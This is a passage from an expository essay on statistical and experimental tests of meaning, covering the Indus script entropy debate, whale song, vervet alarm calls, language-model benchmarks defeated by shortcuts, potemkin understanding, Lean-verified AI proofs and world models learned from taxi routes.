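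Both sides assume that the signs meant something, but they disagree about whether the signs record a language. A road sign showing a petrol pump has a meaning, but it doesn't stand for a word in a particular language, so speakers of Polish and Thai can both read it. A test for writing therefore has to separate symbols that record a language from other meaningful symbols, which is harder than separating meaningful symbols from noise.

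### Conditional entropy

As with the shuffled book, a test for language has to consider order. A simple way to do this is to measure how uncertain the next sign is for someone who knows the present one. This quantity is the conditional entropy:

C = −Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ P(j | i) log P(j | i)

Here P(i) is the fraction of signs in the text that are sign i, and P(j | i) is the probability that the sign immediately after sign i is sign j. If the logarithms are to base 2, the result is in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

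An invented script has two signs, A and B. The sign after an A is always B, but the sign after a B is equally likely to be either, as in ABBABABBBAB. In a long text, a third of the signs are A. The next sign has no uncertainty after an A and one bit after a B, so C = ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 1 = 0.67 bits. The table compares this script with three other ways of producing As and Bs.

| Source of the signs | Share of A | Entropy of a single sign | Conditional entropy |
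|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strict alternation, ABABAB | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The invented script | 33% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Loaded coin | 17.4% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The loaded coin has the same conditional entropy as the script, although each toss is independent of the last. The coin's next toss is fairly predictable only because B comes up so often. The script differs from the coin in the gap between the last two columns, because knowing the present sign in the script reduces the uncertainty about the next one.

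### What the 2009 study compared

Rao, Yadav and colleagues, in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* (2009), calculated conditional entropy for 1,548 lines of Indus text containing 7,000 occurrences of 417 different signs. They compared the result with those for Sumerian, Old Tamil, Vedic Sanskrit and English, analysing English both by word and by character. They also compared it with results for human DNA, bacterial proteins, a computer program in Fortran and two artificial sets of signs, one in which every sign was equally likely to follow every other and one in which each sign had a single fixed successor.

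The Indus value fell between those for English words and English characters, and was closest to those for Sumerian and Old Tamil. DNA and proteins had substantially higher entropy, and Fortran had lower. Each Indus sign also clearly depends in part on the one before it. On average, someone guessing the next sign from overall frequencies alone faces the equivalent of about 69 equally likely choices, and knowing the previous sign reduces that to about 27. Knowing earlier signs as well hardly helps. Rao and colleagues concluded that their results "increase the probability that the script represents language".

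### Real symbols in place of invented ones

Within days, Farmer, Sproat and Witzel (2009), in *A Refutation of the Claimed Refutation of the Nonlinguistic Nature of Indus Symbols*, objected that the two artificial sets resembled no ancient symbol system. They argued that almost anything people make would fall between complete disorder and complete rigidity, so the result showed only that the signs have some rough structure, which scholars had known since the 1920s. They also cited their earlier finding that sign frequencies in medieval heraldry overlap with those in the Indus inscriptions and in natural languages.

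The complaint about invented data does not apply to the DNA, the proteins or the Fortran program, but these are odd stand-ins for emblems on a seal. *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (Sproat, 2014) compares measuring DNA by its four bases to measuring English by the ones and zeros in a computer file. *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices of the General Science Journals* (Sproat, 2010) explains why the artificial extremes are also unlikely in practice. If one sign always followed another, the second would add no information. Signs are also unlikely to be equally common, because the things they stand for are not equally common.

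Sproat then generated Indus signs at random, like the As and Bs from the loaded coin. He gave each sign its real frequency but ignored the sign before it, and got a curve much like the one in the 2009 study. Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010), in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language*, replied that such random texts lack the gap between single-sign and conditional entropy found in both the Indus signs and real languages. They also measured the entropy of blocks of up to six signs, and the Indus texts were again close to languages.

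This is a fair answer to the loaded coin, but other processes without language do produce the gap. The statistician Cosma Shalizi had already built one, described in *That Word Does Not Exist In Any Language* (2009). His program has two separate sets of symbols and nearly always draws the next symbol from the same set as the last. He compares this to Renaissance paintings, in which John the Baptist and Leda's swan are unlikely to appear together. Shalizi matched only the general pattern of the Indus results, not their exact values.

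Artificial counterexamples can show that a test may fail, but finding out how often it does requires real symbols. By 2014 Sproat had collected seven systems that he classed as non-linguistic, including totem poles, the painted stars on Pennsylvania German barns, rows of weather-forecast icons, and the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones (*kudurrus*). He compared them with fourteen sets of texts in real writing systems.

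The two groups overlapped. Chinese had the lowest conditional entropy and the boundary stones had the highest, although Rao and colleagues had expected the stones to be near the rigid extreme. The Indus signs were in the middle, among systems from both groups. A statistical test found no reliable difference between the groups (p = 0.54), and the block measurements also overlapped. With only 21 systems, the test could have missed a modest difference. Small samples also raise entropy, and the boundary stone sample had only 939 symbols. When Sproat cut a sample of Arabic newspaper headlines from 10,000 lines to 100, the entropy rose, but not by enough to explain the result.

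He also ran a method that Rob Lee and colleagues had used in 2010 to argue that the carved symbols of the Picts, an early people of Scotland, were writing. It classified six of his seven non-linguistic systems as writing, and it classified the barn stars, which are probably decoration, as letters. When an earlier test had classified the boundary stones as writing, Lee's group accepted the result, citing a definition of writing as any conventional marks that communicate information. Under that definition, classifying the Pictish symbols as writing doesn't show that they encoded language, only that they communicated something, which nobody doubted.

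### Adding up weak evidence

Rao and colleagues reply that they offered entropy as part of a cumulative case, not as proof, alongside seven other properties that the Indus signs share with scripts. They compare this to seeing something move in a dim jungle and then noticing stripes. The animal could be a zebra, but the stripes make a tiger more likely, even if the observer has never checked whether antelopes have stripes.

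The form of this argument is sound, and it follows the same rule as the example of Maria's keys. But stripes favour the tiger only because they are more common among tigers than among the other animals that might be there, and most people know enough about animals to judge this. In 2009 nobody knew whether a middling conditional entropy was more common among scripts than among emblems. Sproat's later comparison suggests that it is about equally common in both, which would make the likelihood ratio close to 1.

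The other seven properties need the same check. Rao and colleagues argue that a non-linguistic system might have one or two of them but would very rarely have them all. In *Reply to Rao et al. and Lee et al.* (2010), Sproat describes how many of them the Mesopotamian god symbols have.

| Property of the Indus signs | The same property in the god symbols |
|---|---|
| Signs stand in a line | Often; otherwise they circle the top of the stone |
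| Texts have a direction | Yes, with more important gods first |
| Signs can be joined or modified | Often joined |
| Frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law | Yes |
| Some signs prefer certain positions | Yes |
| People used them on many materials | Mostly stones, but also a necklace shown in a carving |
| Same signs abroad, in a different order | No parallel given |

The last property may be the most useful of the seven. Indus texts found in Mesopotamia and the Persian Gulf use familiar signs in unusual sequences, as we might expect if someone had used the signs to write a foreign language. But the published comparison covers only four such texts, and if the signs were emblems, people with different customs could also have arranged them differently.

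The strength of a cumulative case also depends on whether its items are independent, meaning here that once we know whether a system is writing, finding one property doesn't make another more likely. Suppose each of the eight properties, including entropy, is twice as likely in a script as in a set of emblems. If they are independent, finding all eight multiplies the odds that the system is a script by 2⁸, or 256. But standing in a line, having a direction, preferring certain positions and having middling entropy could all come from one habit of setting out signs in a customary order. Those four would then count as one property, and the odds would be multiplied by only 2⁵, or 32. The size of each ratio matters even more. If each property were only 1.2 times as likely in a script, the two results would be 4.3 and 2.5. These ratios are invented, but nobody in the dispute has measured the real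 ones.

The shortness of the inscriptions also has to be weighed, and Farmer and colleagues think it is the best argument that they are not writing. Rao's web page *Rebuttal of Sproat, Farmer, et al.'s supposed "refutation"* suggests that longer texts may have existed on cotton, palm leaves or bark that has since rotted, and points out that some early West Asian writing is just as short. Farmer and colleagues answer that they know of no literate society that wrote long texts only on perishable materials.

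Sproat's best measure has a weakness similar to Rao's. It is the share of repeated signs in a text that stand right next to the sign they repeat. In AABACDB, three signs are repeats and one is adjacent, so the score is 0.33. The Indus seals score 0.58. Five of the seven non-linguistic systems score clearly above 0.10, but only one of the fourteen writing samples does, so a high score seems about ten times as likely for a non-linguistic system as for writing. When Sproat trained 100 simple classifiers on this and other measures, 98 classified the Indus seals as non-linguistic.

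The exception among the scripts, though, is Sumerian, and Sproat attributes its high score to the way he divided it into short texts. Real writing can therefore fail the test when it comes in short pieces, and the Indus inscriptions were already known to be short. Much of that factor of ten may come from counting the argument from brevity twice. The 98 classifiers also don't provide 98 independent pieces of evidence, because they were trained on overlapping selections of the same 21 systems.

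In *On statistical measures and ancient writing systems* (2015), Rao, Lee and colleagues stood by their findings and argued that Sproat's entropy results seem to favour their view. But one would expect those results whether the signs were writing or emblems. Both sides agree that a convincing decipherment would settle the question in favour of writing. Without one, archaeological evidence about seals, trade and the absence of ink pots seems more informative than the entropy.

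### Cutting whale song into units

The statistics for humpback whale song are better than those for the Indus signs, and the claims about meaning are much more modest. Only males sing. Most males in a population sing the same song at any one time, and they learn it from one another. The song changes gradually, and sometimes a neighbouring population's song replaces it entirely.

Whale song has no marked boundaries like the spaces between printed words. To divide it into units, Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, borrowed a method from research on infants, who also hear speech without reliable gaps. In "hungry puppy", the syllable "hun" makes "gry" quite likely, but many syllables can follow "gry". An infant who notices this drop in predictability has probably found the end of a word.

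The team applied this to eight years of recordings from New Caledonia, whose sounds include grunts, squeaks and moans. For each year, they calculated how likely each sound was to follow the one before, and they cut the song wherever this probability fell to less than half the previous one. A fall from 0.95 to 0.45 produces a cut, but a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 does not. One resulting unit was a pulsed moan followed by three pairs of squeaks.

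The frequencies of these units approximately followed Zipf's law. On a logarithmic graph, a straight line accounted for 93 per cent of the variation, a closer fit than for single sounds or for the themes that human listeners had marked. More frequent units also tended to be shorter, as frequent words do.

In National Geographic's *What the science of baby-speak can tell us about whale songs*, Kirby recalls fearing that the method itself had produced the pattern. To test this, the team shuffled the sounds within each song 1,000 times and repeated the whole procedure. None of the shuffled versions fitted the pattern nearly as well as the real songs. The team then kept the real songs but moved all the cuts along by a random number of sounds, so that the units had the same lengths but no longer ended at drops in predictability. The original units again fitted far better, and other cutting thresholds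 gave similar results.

These null models are well chosen, because any slope that comes merely from ranking and counting the same data would also appear in the altered songs. The comparison is therefore good evidence that whale song contains recurring units that a learner could find from the order of the sounds. It does not test for meaning, because none of the altered songs keeps the real song's structure while removing its meaning.

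### Learning as the cause

Arnon and colleagues explain the pattern by how language and song pass from one generation to the next. Sequences are easier to learn when their parts are predictable and a few of those parts are very common. Learners will reproduce the easy parts more accurately, so over many generations a system may drift towards this structure, whatever people or whales use it for.

Experiments with people support this. *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* describes a memory game in which participants passed on sequences. Neither the sequences nor their parts had any meaning, but language-like statistics still emerged. In a related experiment, *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* (2025), shorter units became more frequent from the first generation of copying. The average correlation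 between length and frequency was −0.31, close to the −0.3 typical of natural languages, although the participants were not communicating anything. As a null model, the memory game challenges the use of these laws as a sign of meaning more than random typing does, because its players learn and remember sequences much as speakers do.

The case for whales is less direct because nobody can run such a chain of learners with them. Arnon and colleagues predict that their method will find the same distribution in other animals that learn their songs, and suggest testing songbirds next. *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song* already reports an excellent fit to Mandelbrot's more flexible version of the law, but that analysis counted syllables rather than units segmented the way infants segment speech. A comparison with animals that inherit their calls would also help, because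 finding the same distribution in those calls would weaken the explanation.

Ellen Garland, who co-wrote the study, said in Hebrew University's *Whale Song Has Structure Similar to Human Language* (2025) that whale song "lacks semantic meaning" and may be more like music. Melodies also have Zipf-like statistics, but a group of notes doesn't refer to anything the way the word "keys" does, and nobody has shown that units of whale song refer to things or combine into statements. The published article is more cautious, stating that researchers have little understanding of what the songs mean to whales, if anything. It sets aside explanations based on meaning because earlier work gave no reason to expect the songs to have meaning. The data would look the same if a few units had meanings that nobody has noticed.

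### Playing a call without its cause

Evidence about meaning has to connect a sound to something besides other sounds. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler published an experiment that did this with wild vervet monkeys in Kenya. Vervets give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When a leopard appears and the monkeys run into the trees, an observer can't tell whether they are reacting to the call or to the leopard, so the researchers played recorded calls when no predator was present. The monkeys ran into trees after leopard calls, looked up after eagle calls and looked down after snake calls.

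A playback presents the alarm call without the predator that usually causes it. Later experiments on neural networks similarly change an internal state without changing the input. The null model is that the calls merely startle the monkeys, in which case all three should produce the same reaction. The different reactions make that unlikely. They also show the monkeys acting on a false alarm, which matters if a representation must be able to be wrong. Young vervets make mistakes when calling, such as giving eagle calls for harmless birds.

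The experiment leaves open exactly what a call conveys, because "leopard" and "climb a tree" would both send the monkeys up a tree. *Vervets revisited*, a 2015 paper by a group that included Seyfarth and Cheney, re-examined the sounds and noted that vervets give similar calls during aggressive encounters, when there may be no predator. A listener may therefore need to combine the call with its context, and translating each call as the name of a predator now looks too simple. We can still learn more from the monkeys' responses than from call frequencies, because the responses connect each sound to a particular danger.

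Whale researchers have no comparable result for the units in humpback song. According to *When does cultural evolution become cumulative culture?*, behavioural experiments cannot yet show even whether a whale finds a song pleasing. Garland also says it is still an open question whether the units found with the infant method matter to the whales.

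## Tests of language understanding that models passed for the wrong reasons

Researchers can give a language model as many comprehension tests as they care to write, but they need to compare its scores with those of a system that ignores meaning. Two studies from 2019 showed that such a system can score well.

### Judging entailment by shared words

In natural language inference, a program decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". By 2019 several neural networks scored well on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs from crowd workers.

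In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that the networks answered yes whenever every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. This shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 of the 2,419 training pairs it applied to, or 89 per cent. About half of the 261 exceptions had a negation only in the premise, and a network could handle those with another crude rule about the word "not".

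McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a test, HANS, in which this shortcut and two narrower versions of it give the right answer for only half of the 30,000 items.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | Yes |
| Same words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | No |
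| Same run of words | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | No |
| Same complete clause | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | No |

They chose nouns and verbs that go together in any combination, so that a network could not get by on plausibility. (A student reads a book, but a book never reads a student.)

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested whether networks trained on MNLI, a dataset of entailment questions, relied on the shortcut of assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. It tested four networks, including BERT, Google's language model. All four were nearly perfect when the shortcut gave the right answer, but most scores were below 10 per cent when it gave the wrong answer. Scores that low are more informative than scores near 50 per cent, which a network that had learned nothing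 could get by guessing. BERT scored 39 per cent on items like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0 on items that swapped the subject and object.

BERT had the necessary grammar. Other researchers had found that it was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. But training on MNLI rarely required that ability, and networks did better on HANS after training on similar examples. The failure is therefore evidence of what these trained classifiers did, and much weaker evidence of what the underlying model could represent.

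### The word "not"

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test that looked much harder. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that might connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Choosing between them seems to require knowing what a search engine is and why choice matters to a monopoly. Trained people scored 91 per cent, untrained people 80 per cent, and BERT 77 per cent in its best run.

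In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) questioned BERT's high score on a test of choosing which of two warrants connects a reason to a claim. The right warrant contained "not" more often than the wrong one. In 64 per cent of the items only one warrant contained the word, and choosing that warrant was right 61 per cent of the time. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or reason, it still reached 71 per cent, even though it had no argument to understand.

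To remove these cues, they added a copy of every item with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other warrant becomes the right one. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone doesn't indicate whether it is right.

| What BERT could see | Best score, original test | Best score, rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77% | 53% |
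| Reason and warrants | 75% | 50% |
| Claim and warrants | 73% | 52% |
| Warrants only | 71% | 50% |

A test's floor is the score that simple features of the input can reach by themselves. Here it was 71 per cent, and a reader who assumed it was 50 would have badly overrated BERT. The 2017 paper had come close to discovering this. It reported that its networks did no better than guessing when mirrored items were added to the training data, and concluded that nobody could solve the task from words and phrases. That is true of the mirrored items, but the original test still contained many words that helped predict the answer.

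Both tests have been public since 2019, so a high score from a later model on the same items would be hard to interpret. Newer tests of similar skills suggest large improvements. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate premises and a conclusion into a formal language and try to prove or disprove the conclusion. They got 85 to 87 per cent of the problems right on one collection and 70 to 72 per cent on another. When they gave a definite answer of "true" or "false", they were right at least 94 per cent of the time. Models that can do this would probably not confuse the lawyer with the doctors.

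### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Models now pass many exams written for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether passing is evidence of understanding depends on the mistakes that people make.

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. It works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Somebody who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write every haiku wrongly, so one or two questions are enough to find out. Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that returns 1 for every string it counts as valid and 0 for every other. They write f* for the correct interpretation and F_h for all the interpretations a person might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S that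 only a person with the correct interpretation can get entirely right:

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A keystone is a set of questions that people answer entirely correctly only if they understand the concept being tested. A model may answer all of them correctly with a misunderstanding that no person would have, and then get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the facades known as Potemkin villages. They conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if models and people have the same possible interpretations of the concept. It would also be enough if every way a model could misunderstand the concept led to at least one wrong answer in the keystone, even if no person would misunderstand it that way. Nobody has shown that even this weaker condition holds.

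One study treated a correct definition as a sign of understanding, then tested whether models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to classify examples of those concepts, the published failure rate was 0.55. This rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing. The table gives the share of wrong answers without doubling.

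| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 27.5% | 23.5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Write an example | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that the word didn't rhyme. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar contrast in law. Models that took a Polish exam for members of an appeals body averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but under 40 per cent for legal reasoning.

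The results show that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept. This is to be expected, since definitions of "haiku" are common on the web and a system could repeat one without being able to count syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues also claim that people don't fail in this way, but this has less support. They report no human scores on the same tasks, only examples of mistakes that they think people who understood the concept wouldn't make. Plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it. The paper raises a version of this objection and answers it by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. This requirement improved later answers only modestly, but that doesn't show how people would have done.

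An automated version of the test has a different problem, which is that it may count simple mistakes as potemkins. A model writes a new question about a concept, answers it and then grades its own answer, and every unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. The overall rate was 0.62, which is double the 31 per cent of grades that were unexpected. In the published example, Claude correctly answers that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, but does not accept that answer when grading it. This is a real inconsistency, but the model may simply have miscounted the generations. Consistency also varied widely between models. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases when judging examples it had written, while the reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2 per cent.

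### One rule used in five ways

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran a similar test on more recent models in *PotARCin*, using rules that a computer can check. They used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles. They and two other models were then given five more tasks for each puzzle: write the rule as a program, tell valid pairs from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models passed all five tasks for only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles.

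Some of this drop would occur even if failures on the tasks were independent, since a model that passed each task 90 per cent of the time would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Stronger evidence comes from 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had initially passed every task. Giving it the five different tasks once each exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, and giving it the same task five times exposed one in 20.2 per cent. Without the noisiest task, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. Most of the failures therefore look like unreliability, which any repeated test would expose, and only a small part looks like a concept that the model can use for one purpose but not for another.

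Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but failed another task, its answer to that task matched its own program only 21 per cent of the time. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer can hardly match a correct program. The figure shows only that most of these errors did not come from a mistaken idea of the rule.

The models did far worse on 50 puzzles that the researchers wrote themselves, passing all five tasks for 1 to 8 per cent of them. On the task of judging pairs, Gemini scored 19 per cent and MiniMax M2.5 scored 14 per cent, while a program that always answers "invalid" would score 16 per cent. But the models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and there is again no human score for the five tasks. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it found the right output grid.

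### Removing a particular shortcut

A better test starts from a suspected shortcut and makes it useless. The table lists four designs, with invented examples.

| Design | Example | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Every dax is a blick. Pim is a dax. Is Pim a blick? | Knowing facts about the things mentioned |
| Altered conventions | What is 36 + 47 in base 9? | Repeating the usual answer |
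| Paraphrase consistency | The same question in several wordings | Reacting to one familiar wording |
| Items written after training | A puzzle composed last week | Remembering the item and its answer |

The word "dax" refers to nothing, and its only role in inference comes from the sentences in the question. A correct answer can therefore be evidence only about inference. Because the answer to a yes-or-no question is easy to guess, researchers also need to check the reasoning steps. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) did this with frontier models at three dates over eighteen months, using deduction problems that were unlikely to be in the training data. If a program answered such questions correctly for chains of any length, it would be hard to say what it lacked as far as inference is concerned, even if it worked by matching patterns of letters.

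In base 9, each column carries at nine, so 36 + 47 is 84. A model that has only memorised ordinary sums would answer 83. Success on these problems is more informative than failure, because people who understand addition also make mistakes in base 9.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) partly deals with this problem. It gave eleven frontier models the formal rules of a programming language, in a standard version and in one with meanings swapped, as if the plus sign meant subtraction. Most models translated the rules into English and back almost perfectly in both versions. So when they later failed to reason by the rules, it was probably not because they couldn't read them.

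Models can also respond to the familiar version of a text instead of the one they are given. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions with something removed or changed. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes they filled in the missing part themselves, and sometimes they identified the problem in their written reasoning but still accepted the definition.

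A test with altered rules still needs both legal and illegal items. In *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026), GPT-5.5 read the rules of a database and judged 50 legal and 50 illegal states. It called all 100 illegal, so it would have scored full marks on a test with only illegal states. It named the right type of violation for 41 of the illegal states, so it wasn't answering blindly. A single misreading of the rules could produce this result. In a variant where the model could query the database, it did misread some rules, such as the convention for a record's initial state.

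*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the accuracy of frontier models on a fixed set of rules changed with the prompt format and the model version. Some of the paper's earlier figures did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompt. The errors were concentrated in rules with nested exceptions. In the hardest case, about a 59-year-old veteran, two Claude models were wrong in all three runs because they confused two exemptions, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. All the models scored 100 per cent on another set of rules. One score from one prompt on one day is therefore weak evidence for or against understanding.

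A model cannot have memorized test items written after its training, but a new item may still closely resemble an old one. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) presents research-level problems, written by physicists, whose final answers could not be found by searching the web. The answers are formulas or working functions, which are hard to guess. Even so, the physicists may have solved a problem by a standard method, so it may still resemble older problems.

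### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes as arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof's Lean code runs to 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), whose title mocks the view that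 language models only repeat what they have read.

A model cannot recall a proof that did not exist, and OpenAI's model did not always repeat what experts believed. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger, was 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4.

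Lean also rules out lenient grading, in which a person might read sense into a vague answer, as A did with the octopus. Blind search can't explain the results either. In principle, a program could submit every possible string of symbols to Lean until one passed, without understanding anything. But there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of just 100 characters in an alphabet of 50, and the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Only 21 per cent of them are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Hints from people are also unlikely to explain most of the results, because OpenAI said that nearly all of them came from one agent and one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

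The proofs don't rule out recombination of known methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative and adds that human mathematicians also reuse a few tricks. Using a method in a new field requires working out whether its conditions hold there, so this kind of recombination is evidence of inference. Some of the work also went beyond known methods. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that its proof relies on "a completely new bizarre code".

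The proofs are therefore very strong evidence that a model can work out which mathematical statements follow from others. If a word's meaning is its role in inference, they are also evidence that the model represents meaning, at least for words like "prime", which mathematicians define entirely by relations to other terms. It is less clear how far this evidence extends beyond mathematics. We would expect a person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis to solve a puzzle with coloured grids, because we know how abilities go together in people. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument is a reason not to assume that abilities go together in the same way in models.

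In the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a model used mathematics correctly but explained it poorly. Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI, with irrelevant citations and no explanation of why earlier impossibility results did not apply. GPT-4o had the opposite problem with a rhyme scheme, which it could explain but not use. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. By that standard, a correct proof that nobody can follow is unfinished, but readers' difficulty with it doesn't show that the model failed to follow its own argument.

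None of this bears on reference, because Lean accepts a proof for its form. If someone replaced "prime" with "dax" in every definition and every step, Lean would still accept the proof. What the symbols refer to matters only when someone translates the original problem into Lean, because the formal statement has to express what mathematicians meant. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* found that 98 to 99 per cent of GPT-5's translations compiled under the paper's main methods, which shows that they were well formed but not that they matched the original problems. People can judge the match by reading the formal statement. One of the October results excludes zeros of the zeta function from part of the region where they might lie, and Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

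## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without a coherent model

Proofs test whether a model can make deductions. Keeping track of a changing situation, like the one in Maria's story, is a different ability. Researchers can study it by training a network on a world they know completely. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the streets of Manhattan to test whether a network that gives good directions has a world model, meaning an internal state that tracks the situation a sequence describes as that situation changes.

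### Learning Manhattan from directions

The study used the pickup and drop-off points in New York's taxi records and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. It turned each ride into a line of text containing the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions such as "N NW NE", and an end marker. The networks received this text but not the map.

There were three sets of rides: 2.9 million that followed the shortest route, 31 million that followed the shortest route after random changes to the length of each street, to imitate traffic, and 91 million that wandered at random. The networks had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

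In all three cases, the network's top choice for the next move was legal almost 100 per cent of the time. Given a new pair of points, the networks produced a legal route 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations in more than 90 per cent of examples.

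### Same place or different place

An invented example shows why a high rate of legal moves proves little. A straight street runs fifty blocks east and fifty blocks west of a taxi's starting point. A program counts the taxi's moves east but does not subtract its moves west. It allows moves east until it has counted fifty, and it always allows moves west.

| Moves so far | Where the taxi is | Further moves east that are legal | Further moves east that the program allows |
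|---|---|---|---|
| East | One block east | 49 | 49 |
| West, east, east | One block east | 49 | 48 |
| West, east | Starting point | 50 | 49 |

On rides of twenty moves, the taxi never reaches either end of the street, so the program is right about every next move. But it treats the first two histories differently, although they lead to the same corner, and the first and third alike, although they lead to different corners.

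The street is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which each legal move leads to exactly one next state. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that, if no states are redundant, then for any two states some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. That sequence may be long. Here it takes fifty moves east to tell the starting point from the next corner, so testing single moves does not reveal the difference.

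Vafa and colleagues turned this into two measures. Let L(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q, and let Lₘ(s) be the set that the model allows after history s. The model allows a continuation if it gives each move in it a probability above 1 per cent. The boundary Bₘ(s₁, s₂) contains the shortest continuations that the model allows after s₁ but not after s₂, and B(q₁, q₂) is the true boundary between the corresponding states.

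Compression uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. Nothing should separate them, so a pair scores 1 if Bₘ(s₁, s₂) is empty and 0 otherwise. Distinction uses pairs that lead to different states, and has two parts:

recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (Lₘ(s₁) \ Lₘ(s₂))| ÷ |B(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |Bₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| ÷ |Bₘ(s₁, s₂)|

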